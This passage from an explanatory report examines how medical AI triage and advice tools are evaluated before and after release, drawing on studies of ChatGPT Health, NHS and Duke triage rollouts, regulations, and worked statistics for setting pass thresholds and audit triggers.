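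Requiring a report to pass on all four qualities also causes more false alarms. If a grader wrongly gives a 1 on each quality 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, the rule blocks 18.5% of good reports. Armstrong and colleagues found that agreement varied between the qualities, and they say the AI grading needs more training and validation before clinics use it.

### A chatbot and a rubric that changed together

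Poor ratings of a whole tool can lead the team to change the tool, the rubric or both. Maw and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health*. Their chatbot asks emergency department patients about problems such as unstable housing, hunger and violence at home, and passes the answers to the care team.

A social worker with more than 20 years' experience played the patient in 27 invented scenarios. She, a nurse practitioner and a physician then rated every conversation independently against ten yes/no criteria. Nearly all the ratings were positive for respectful language, accurate understanding and adapting questions to the patient. Three criteria did much worse. The published proportions correspond to these counts:

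| Criterion | Nurse practitioner | Social worker | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised and responded to safety concerns | 15 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Collected enough information | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Explored the relevant needs systematically | 11 of 27 | 10 of 27 | 20 of 27 |

If the team had required 80% of safety ratings to be positive, the chatbot would have passed on the physician's ratings (93%) and failed on those of the other two reviewers (56% and 59%). Maw and colleagues call the pooled safety figure of 69% "agreement", but it is the share of the 81 ratings that were positive. The reviewers agreed about which conversations were unsafe no more often than expected by chance (kappa −0.04).

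Ratings were worst in the four scenarios with urgent needs, such as a suicidal patient, where only 5 of 12 safety ratings were positive. Maw and colleagues attribute the low scores to the chatbot's design. It was instructed to stop and alert the care team when it detected an emergency, but the reviewers expected it to ask more questions first. A better-worded safety criterion could have revealed earlier that the designers and reviewers had different ideas of the chatbot's job.

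That explanation covers only some of the failures. The reviewers also noted that the chatbot didn't always stop when a patient said something that might signal a physical emergency, and the social worker wrote that it had missed hints of violence. The physician marked safety as met in 25 of 27 conversations, so anyone reading only those scores would have missed the physician's concern about patients who report trouble breathing.

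The team then planned changes to both the chatbot and the rubric:

- If the chatbot suspects a medical emergency, it will ask whether the patient has a new complaint that they want the medical team to look at. If they say yes, it will tell them to press the call button and will end the screening.
- Before finishing, it will ask about any other concerns and explain that the care team will receive the answers.
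- The safety criterion will become "recognition of physical and mental health emergencies", because a polite conversation can still miss an emergency.

These are sensible changes, though the first relies on the patient to recognise that a symptom needs attention. They also make the old and new scores hard to compare, since a higher score could come from a better chatbot or an easier criterion. To find out which, the team could re-rate the old conversations with the new rubric.

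Maw and colleagues mention explicit performance thresholds for deployment but give no number. They present the work as preparation for a real test and plan to use outside reviewers, patients and repeated runs next. Testing more emergencies is just as important, because even if the new version handled four urgent scenarios perfectly, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 53%.

### 700,000 reviewed responses and no published pass mark

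OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a much larger programme of physician review. It reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, and that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for accuracy, clarity, completeness and suitable caution. The company uses this feedback to write rubrics and find faults in its models.

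The physicians reviewed the 700,000 responses over a long period to help OpenAI define and measure good answers, so that number is not the size of a release test. It also doesn't show how many of the responses came from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that patients now use.

A separate comparison tested the model more directly. Physicians wrote responses to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. Another panel of physicians then compared these with responses from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians and the older models on every criterion, including accuracy, completeness and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or referrals less often than the physicians did.

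This is good evidence that the model's written answers compare well with physicians'. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from physicians, or how often panel members agreed. The panel's expectations could have affected its scores, and so could the length of the answers, as in Bologna and colleagues' study.

OpenAI also gives no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would have delayed the release. Beating physicians is only a relative standard. The company reports that automated monitors flagged factual problems in 71% fewer health responses than two months earlier, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%.

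### Triage tools already in service

Reports on triage and intake tools in use tend to give workload results. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute, in North Carolina, is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that the share fell from 75% to 26% and identifies the agent as Sage, from Ellipsis Health. Duke expects to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

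So for every 100 calls, about 49 that used to go directly to a nurse no longer do. Many are probably about appointments and paperwork. In others, the caller may mention a symptom in passing. Yesil gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can signal a life-threatening infection in a chemotherapy patient. He argues that fewer calls don't prove that decisions are safer, and that hospitals should track whether the agent passes on the right patients.

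That would be fairly simple to check before expanding the service. If nurses listened to 299 randomly chosen calls that the agent had not passed on to them and found no urgent symptom, they could rule out a miss rate of 1% or more among all such calls.

The NHS in England has similar plans on a larger scale. Its app will include an AI triage tool that asks patients about their symptoms and adapts its questions to their answers. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* says the tool will reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028. The announcement followed a trial at a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and patient satisfaction held steady.

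NHS England's announcement doesn't include an under-triage rate or any results from clinicians' review of the tool's advice. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that NHS England also hasn't said how many patients used the tool or whether it reduced the practice's total workload. A shorter phone queue might only mean that the same requests arrived online.

Accounts of the tool also differ on how much a clinician checks. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes the tool writing a summary, which a clinician reviews before the practice contacts the patient. NHS England describes both this route and a second, in which the tool itself directs patients to a service such as a pharmacy, A&E or self-care advice. A clinician can correct a mistake on the first route, but a patient wrongly sent to a pharmacy on the second may not speak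 to a clinician until much later, so the second route needs a stricter release rule.

Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, set out the plan for an independent evaluation by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe. They write that final triage decisions in the NHS are still subject to human review, although policymakers and developers are discussing full automation. They will also propose how to evaluate and monitor these tools, which would help the NHS write national guidance. They expect to finish at the end of January 2027, so part of the expansion to 200,000 patients may happen before that guidance exists.

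### What official rules require

The government has said that AI triage in the NHS App will follow clinical safety standards and have rigorous evaluations of health outcomes, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* record. DCB0160, the main standard for organisations that introduce health software, requires them to keep a hazard log of the ways the software could harm patients and to write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. In NHS England's *Digital triage clinical risk summary* (2021), a national team used this approach for an earlier generation of online triage, listing the risks and the steps that general practices should take to reduce them.

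For the man with asthma, a hazard log might include "the tool tells a patient with a worsening attack to wait". The team would record how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and what would prevent it, such as a fixed question about rescue inhaler use. They can use reviewers' ratings to estimate the likelihood. But the standard sets no maximum under-triage rate and no minimum number of outputs to review, so two organisations could follow it and accept quite different risks.

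The official AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Adopters guidance* also covers how to assess the evidence for a technology before adopting it. Many people in the field want firmer requirements. HTN reports that 61% of respondents in research for a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare considered the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasts the NHS's AI plans with new medicines, which go through regulatory approval and usually randomised trials before doctors use them widely. In polling of the public reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*, 72% wanted strong evidence even if it slowed the introduction of AI tools.

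California's Assembly Bill 3030 took effect in January 2025. When a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters, the message must include a notice saying so and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the message.

California's rule lets a reviewed message reach patients without a warning, which gives clinics a reason to have someone read each one. But it sets no standard for how well they read it, so a clinician can meet the requirement by approving a draft after a few seconds. A reviewed message may also be no safer than an unreviewed one, since the physicians overseeing Google's g-AMIE system seldom improved its diagnostic quality with their edits. The law covers healthcare providers and doesn't apply when someone asks a consumer chatbot for advice.

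In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that releases an AI system in stages. The system, from the company Doctronic, renews certain prescriptions. Under the terms announced at launch, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

Counting each class separately makes sense because a thousand correct renewals of one kind of drug are little evidence about another. But 250 is a modest number. Even if physicians found no errors in 250 independent renewals, the true error rate for that class could be as high as 1.2%. A staged rule also needs a limit on how many errors a class can have before it must stay under full review, and criteria for returning it to full review later.

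### Writing a release rule for a triage tool

None of these examples gives a team a complete rule that it could copy. A rule for a triage tool with four urgency levels might look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

- Reviewers judge 400 emergencies and 400 less urgent cases, none of which the developers have seen.
- The tool passes if it under-triages no more than 12 of the emergencies and over-triages no more than 120 of the less urgent cases.
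- One confirmed failure on a short list of must-pass criteria stops the release, whatever the totals are.
- The clinician responsible for safety can withhold a tool that passes. Nobody can release a tool that fails until it has been changed and has passed a new test.
- A new underlying model, new instructions, a new group of patients or a serious incident requires a new review.

The team is willing to accept an under-triage rate of 5%, which would be 20 of 400 emergencies. It sets the limit at 12 because a tool with a true rate above 5% could, by chance, under-triage 20 or fewer in the sample. The table shows how often tools with different true rates would pass under each limit.

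| True under-triage rate | Passes with up to 20 errors | Passes with up to 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost always | 94% |
| 3% | 99% | 58% |
| 5% | 56% | 4% |
| 6% | 23% | less than 1% |

With a limit of 20, the team would release a tool with a true rate of 6%, which is worse than its own standard, nearly a quarter of the time. With a limit of 12, it would almost never do so, but it would reject a tool with a true rate of 3% about four times in ten. Reviewing more emergencies reduces both kinds of mistake. If the team can't review more, it has to decide which mistake is worse, and for emergencies, releasing the bad tool is usually worse.

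The team should choose the limit before it sees any results. Verily's team set its 5% limit in advance. Without that limit, it could easily have described the symptom tool's 6.9% under-triage of urgent cases as low. The choice of limit depends partly on values. If a million people use a tool in a year and 2% of them have an emergency, a 5% under-triage rate means 1,000 people with emergencies receive advice that is not urgent enough. Reviewers can estimate that number, but those responsible for the tool have to decide whether it is acceptable and compare it with what happens to patients without the tool.

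The rule should also limit the number of attempts. With a limit of 20 errors, a tool whose true error rate is 6% has a 23% chance of passing a single test, but a 55% chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh samples, even if nobody improves it. A failed tool should therefore be retested only after its developers have changed something that could plausibly fix the fault. The team should publish the failed attempts along with the successful one.

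Each urgency level needs its own error limit because emergencies are rare among real users. If 2% of users have an emergency and the tool under-triages half of them, those errors add only one percentage point to its overall error rate, so it could still meet an overall limit of 3%. The limit on over-triage stops a developer from passing the emergency test with a tool that sends everyone to hospital.

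Must-pass failures need a different rule, since even one may reveal a fault that will harm many people. But if the rule is "no failures in the sample", a team can make its tool more likely to pass by reviewing fewer outputs, unless the rule also sets a minimum number. If a tool gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, reviewers have a 33% chance of finding at least one example in 400 outputs but only a 3% chance in 30. When reviewers find a failure, the team should look for its cause and write new cases that test for the same fault.

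Someone will eventually want to overrule the result. A developer may argue, perhaps correctly, that the 13th under-triaged emergency was a borderline case. Physicians should settle borderline cases when they set the reference standard, before anyone knows which ones the tool got wrong. After that, it is safest to allow overrides only to stop a release, so that a reviewer can act on a danger the rubric missed but a manager can't push a failed tool through to meet a launch date.

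The person who decides should also have no financial stake in the launch. In the social needs study, the team took a similar precaution with its ratings by excluding the chatbot's main designer, who co-founded the company that plans to deploy it. NHS standards assign a similar decision to a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who approves the safety case. For single outputs such as the Stanford scan reports, any reader could hold a report back. If the rule had blocked a report, only a radiologist who had checked it against the original could send it, with a written reason.

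The last part of the rule sets out when a decision expires, such as when the model changes or the tool moves to new patients. The NHS tool is going from one rural practice in Sussex to 200,000 patients in London, where more people will describe their symptoms in a second language. In the US, makers of AI medical devices can agree some changes with the Food and Drug Administration in advance. Their plan must describe the changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they could bring.

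Problems found after release should also trigger a new review. Since June 2025, UK rules have required makers of medical devices to monitor their products, investigate serious problems and act on them, although not every health AI tool counts as a medical device. For less serious faults, a team can set its own trigger. If it accepts a fault rate of 2% and audits 300 random conversations a month, it should expect about six faults. If it starts a new review whenever it finds 12 or more, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the audit would find 12 or more in the first month only about half the time, and within two months about 79% of the time. One confirmed case of a fault that could kill someone should be enough to trigger a new review.

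## Do good ratings before release mean patients will be safe?

A tool that passes its release rule has done well on the cases its reviewers saw. Patients will be safe only if the test also measured the advice the tool gives in ordinary use, and if people act on that advice. A 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health was mostly about whether a test had measured the advice given in ordinary use. A randomised study with 1,298 members of the public looked at whether people act on the advice.

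### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The best-known result of the ChatGPT Health test, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' own institution, reports this result but adds that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from a diagnostic research centre in San Francisco, Ranji repeats the figure without that qualification and advises patients not to use public chatbots for triage at all.

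The supplement that Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the paper gives the count for each emergency.

| Emergency | Information in the vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms, history and test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms, history and test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history | 0 of 16 |
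| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | Both versions of each | 0 of 128 |

The 52% covers only the first four rows. All the rows together give 33 of 192, or 17%.

The last row shows tests that Ramaswamy and colleagues added after a peer reviewer pointed out that only four of the 30 vignettes with a single correct level were emergencies, which is very few for a paper whose main claim is about emergencies. They tested four textbook emergencies but kept them out of the headline figure because, they said, these are obvious from the start, while the asthma and ketoacidosis cases become obvious only later. They ran the new cases on January 27, more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

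The distinction makes clinical sense, and a pooled figure of 17% would hide a weakness. But it rests on two illnesses, and one of them, ketoacidosis, fits it poorly. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged ketoacidosis from symptoms alone. It made all five errors when it also had blood results, and its explanations described some of the normal values as reassuring. Several of those explanations named ketoacidosis correctly, so a reviewer who scored only the diagnosis would have passed them. The data show a severe problem with one asthma case and a smaller one with ketoacidosis, but the theory about what the two have in common is plausible rather than established.

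The pooled 17%, like the 52%, depends on the mix of cases that the researchers chose. Nobody has measured what share of real emergencies resemble the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. If one in ten did and the rest resembled the textbook cases, the rate would be about 5%. If half did, it would be 26%.

After the revision, the same reviewer said that the tool seemed to do better on all the emergencies combined than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also said that the 960 answers didn't amount to 960 separate tests, because changing details such as the patient's race or sex had little effect on the advice (the design effect again). Another reviewer thought the original title claimed too much by referring to consumer AI in general. The published title names only ChatGPT Health.

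### When "within 48 hours" counts as correct

In 12 of the scenarios with two accepted levels, the accepted answers were "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now". These scenarios included suspected appendicitis, bleeding from the stomach or upper gut, and a hot, swollen joint that might be infected. ChatGPT Health gave one of the two accepted levels in 382 of its 384 answers to them.

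So the same advice to see a doctor within 48 hours counted as correct for suspected appendicitis but as an error for the man with asthma. There are clinical reasons to treat the two differently, but the headline figure depends heavily on how the physicians grouped the cases. If they had accepted both levels for asthma too, ketoacidosis would have been the only clear emergency left in the main test, and the under-triage rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

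The three physicians agreed closely on the levels, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.90. All three co-wrote the study, though, and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement shows that they read those guidelines in much the same way, but not whether emergency physicians elsewhere would choose the same levels.

### Six other models and four formats

The reviewers also objected to the prompt, which required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D, state its confidence as a percentage, and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Real patients don't write like that. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but did not test other wordings.

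Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues first posted *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* in March 2026 and later revised it substantially. In the revised version's main experiment, they gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. Two formats kept the original wording. The other two used a rewrite in a patient's voice, and a physician checked that these rewrites kept the same facts and urgency.

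| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The format made little difference to overall accuracy, but under-triage of the four emergency vignettes ranged from 17% to 50% across formats. The high rates came when the models answered in free text. Putting the case in a patient's words did little harm by itself, since the models did best overall when they read those words and chose a lettered answer.

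Part of the difference comes from how two AI graders converted each free-text answer into a letter. Whenever they rated an emergency answer below D, they rated it C. For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions. The scale also has no level for "today", so advice to be seen within hours got the same letter as advice to be seen in two days.

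By a keyword count, 60% of all the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. In a real conversation the patient could reply and the advice might change, but this test stopped after the first answer.

The models may be partly responsible for the large change in the rate between formats. They wrote a new answer for each format, so a model may have given weaker advice in free text as well as advice that was harder to score. The AcuityBench results support this, because conversational replies began with softer advice. A patient who stops reading at "see a doctor today" has received less urgent advice, whatever the rest of the reply adds. Fraile Navarro and colleagues go too far when they attribute the rate to the measurement and not to the models, as they partly concede elsewhere in the paper.

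Format doesn't always affect results in the same direction. In a smaller experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. All five recommended emergency care every time in free text. When they had to choose a letter, two Claude models still recommended it every time, but GPT-5.2 did so only 4 of 25 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. The first version of the paper, which reported only the part of the work that included this experiment, concluded that natural conversation corrects models' triage errors. The researchers withdrew that general claim after testing the original vignettes.

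### A clinician who disagreed with the standard

To check the AI graders, a physician on the team labelled 24 of the models' answers without seeing the graders' labels. Many of these answers were chosen because they were hard to score. The physician then reviewed 15 cases again because their first label had fallen outside the accepted range or differed from both graders' labels. The physician agreed with at least one grader in all 15 about what the answer literally recommended, but chose a level within the accepted range in only 6 when asked what advice would be appropriate.

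Some of the apparent errors in these cases were therefore disagreements about the right answer. In particular, the physician did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. But 6 of 15 does not estimate how often clinicians would reject the standard, because the team picked those cases for disagreement. It also reflects one physician's opinion against that of three who could consult the guidelines. Settling the matter would take a larger panel with no connection to either study, using one of the methods described earlier for handling split opinions.

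Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. The six models they tested may differ a good deal from the product, which ran on a version of GPT-5-mini according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study log. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes (25%) in the version that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, compared with 17% for the six models, but four answers are too few to conclude much from.

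The individual cases are more informative. On the asthma vignette without test results, the six models chose C in 8 of 12 answers to the original prompt, which partly confirms that finding. On the version with test results, the six models chose the emergency department all 12 times, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 answers. The prompt format was the same, so format alone can't explain the difference. Either the product's model was weaker or something in its configuration made it less cautious.

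Before a team releases a tool, reviewers should judge its advice only after the tool has had a chance to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model gets the same facts if it asks for them.

### 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios

Both studies judged what a model wrote, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, also in *Nature Medicine*) tested what people did with it. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios each to imagine themselves in, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening out. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice.

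The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Three physicians had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
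|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

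Participants without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The first three rows show that relevant conditions were lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, which suggests that participants did not tell them everything that mattered. When a model did mention a relevant condition, many participants still left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

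Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added more. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in that scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one of them, who had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. It told the other, who had not mentioned this, to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail may explain the difference, but the other symptoms were alarming enough that the model should have asked about it.

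There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to current tools. Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain would probably try harder to describe it. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so the fall to about 43% when people used them was much smaller than the fall in naming conditions. The study is better evidence that information gets lost between a person and a chatbot than of how much would be lost with a current one.

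Bean and colleagues also replaced each participant with a language model playing the patient. These results matter more for checks before release, because many of those checks use simulated patients, as Verily's did. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants. Their choices also varied far less, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right level either every time or never. Scenarios where simulated patients did well at choosing a level of care were only slightly more likely to be ones where real participants did well, and for naming conditions they were no more likely.

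Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using the model got the matching scenario right. A team that tests only with exam questions and simulated patients can get good results for a tool that ordinary people can't use well.

### What reviewers of a finished text don't see

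A reviewer usually judges whether an answer suits the patient's message. If the patient left out the main symptom, a mild answer can look appropriate and get full marks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap, because testing starts after somebody has put the patient's problem into words. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients.

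Even the stated reason for a visit can be wrong. In the AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues, two patients who should have been excluded reached the chat because the reason recorded for their appointment was not what they wanted to talk about.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were a best case and that real patients, who give incomplete accounts, would probably get worse advice. Their data support this for mild illness. Among cases that needed only monitoring at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% when it had test results and 95% when it had only symptoms and history, which is all most people at home can offer. The data don't settle the question for emergencies. The tool under-triaged more of them with test results (56%) than without (47%), but the difference could be due to chance.

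Patients also add things that a vignette writer may not think of. In the cases with two accepted levels, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 32 of 240 answers when a remark played down or exaggerated the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 without such a remark. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes the shifts as mostly towards less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 were.

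Patients still have to judge the answer they receive, and how confident the AI seems is a poor guide. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when its triage was right and 76% when it was wrong, and within the same vignette its confidence did not predict whether it was right.

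Some safeguards for patients appear outside the text of the AI's answer. ChatGPT Health can show a banner below its answer with a link to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios in which a patient had suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared with 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also contained normal blood results. The triage advice was the same in both versions, and a reviewer who saw only the text of the answers could not have noticed that the banner was missing.

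A made-up example shows how these losses add up. Suppose 100 people with an emergency use a tool that gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has the important facts and 60% of the time when one is missing. If 30 of them leave out an important fact, about 85 of the 100 get the right advice (95% of 70 plus 60% of 30). If 80% of those follow it, about 68 go to the emergency department because of the tool. Reviewers who rate its answers to complete vignettes would report that it gives the right advice 95% of the time.

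| Change to the tool | People who get the right advice and follow it |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Right advice 99% of the time when it has the facts | 70 |
| Better questions, so that only 15 people leave out a fact | 72 |
| Clearer wording, so that 90% follow the right advice | 76 |

With these numbers, the improvement that reviewers of finished answers would notice most easily does the least good. Different numbers would change the ranking of the improvements, and a team can find its own numbers only by watching people use the tool.

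### Few studies follow patients afterwards

Very few studies have linked reviewers' ratings of an AI tool's answers to what patients did next or how their health turned out. Three recent studies cover parts of this sequence.

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings and patients' own. They also sent patients a survey 14 days after the conversation. They received replies for 95 of 866 conversations, and only 59 of those patients had seen a clinician by then. Of the 46 who had used the structured assistant, 72% raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% of the 13 who had used the plainer chatbot. These groups were too small for the study to detect even a fairly large difference, or to show whether the conversations that clinicians rated highly led to better appointments.

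Brodeur and colleagues checked AMIE's list of possible diagnoses against patients' records eight weeks after the appointment. The list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and the diagnosis it ranked first was correct in 55. Blinded physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The check against records is better evidence than ratings alone, because the records contained facts that emerged after the appointment. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctors who made it had received AMIE's list before the visit. AMIE's management plans never reached patients, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool changed anyone's health.

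The largest of the three measured health directly, but its tool advised clinicians, not patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan facilities. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI help and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI help (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Independent reviewers found no sign that the tool caused harm.

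Agweyu and colleagues' safety review also covered a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, probably the same one, and physicians there found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of cases. If it was the same tool, the two results are compatible, because clinicians can ignore bad advice and most bad advice doesn't lead to a measurable failure within two weeks. A patient using a consumer tool alone has no clinician to filter the advice, so the trial's reassuring result doesn't carry over to consumer tools.

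Trials like this are rare partly because of their size. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, a trial needs about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, and more if it randomises clinicians instead of patients. Studying what people do after using a tool needs far fewer people. A team needs about 290 in each group to detect a rise from 70% to 80% in the share who choose the right level of care. Bean and colleagues had 600 responses per group, and they recommend that developers run this kind of test with real users before release.
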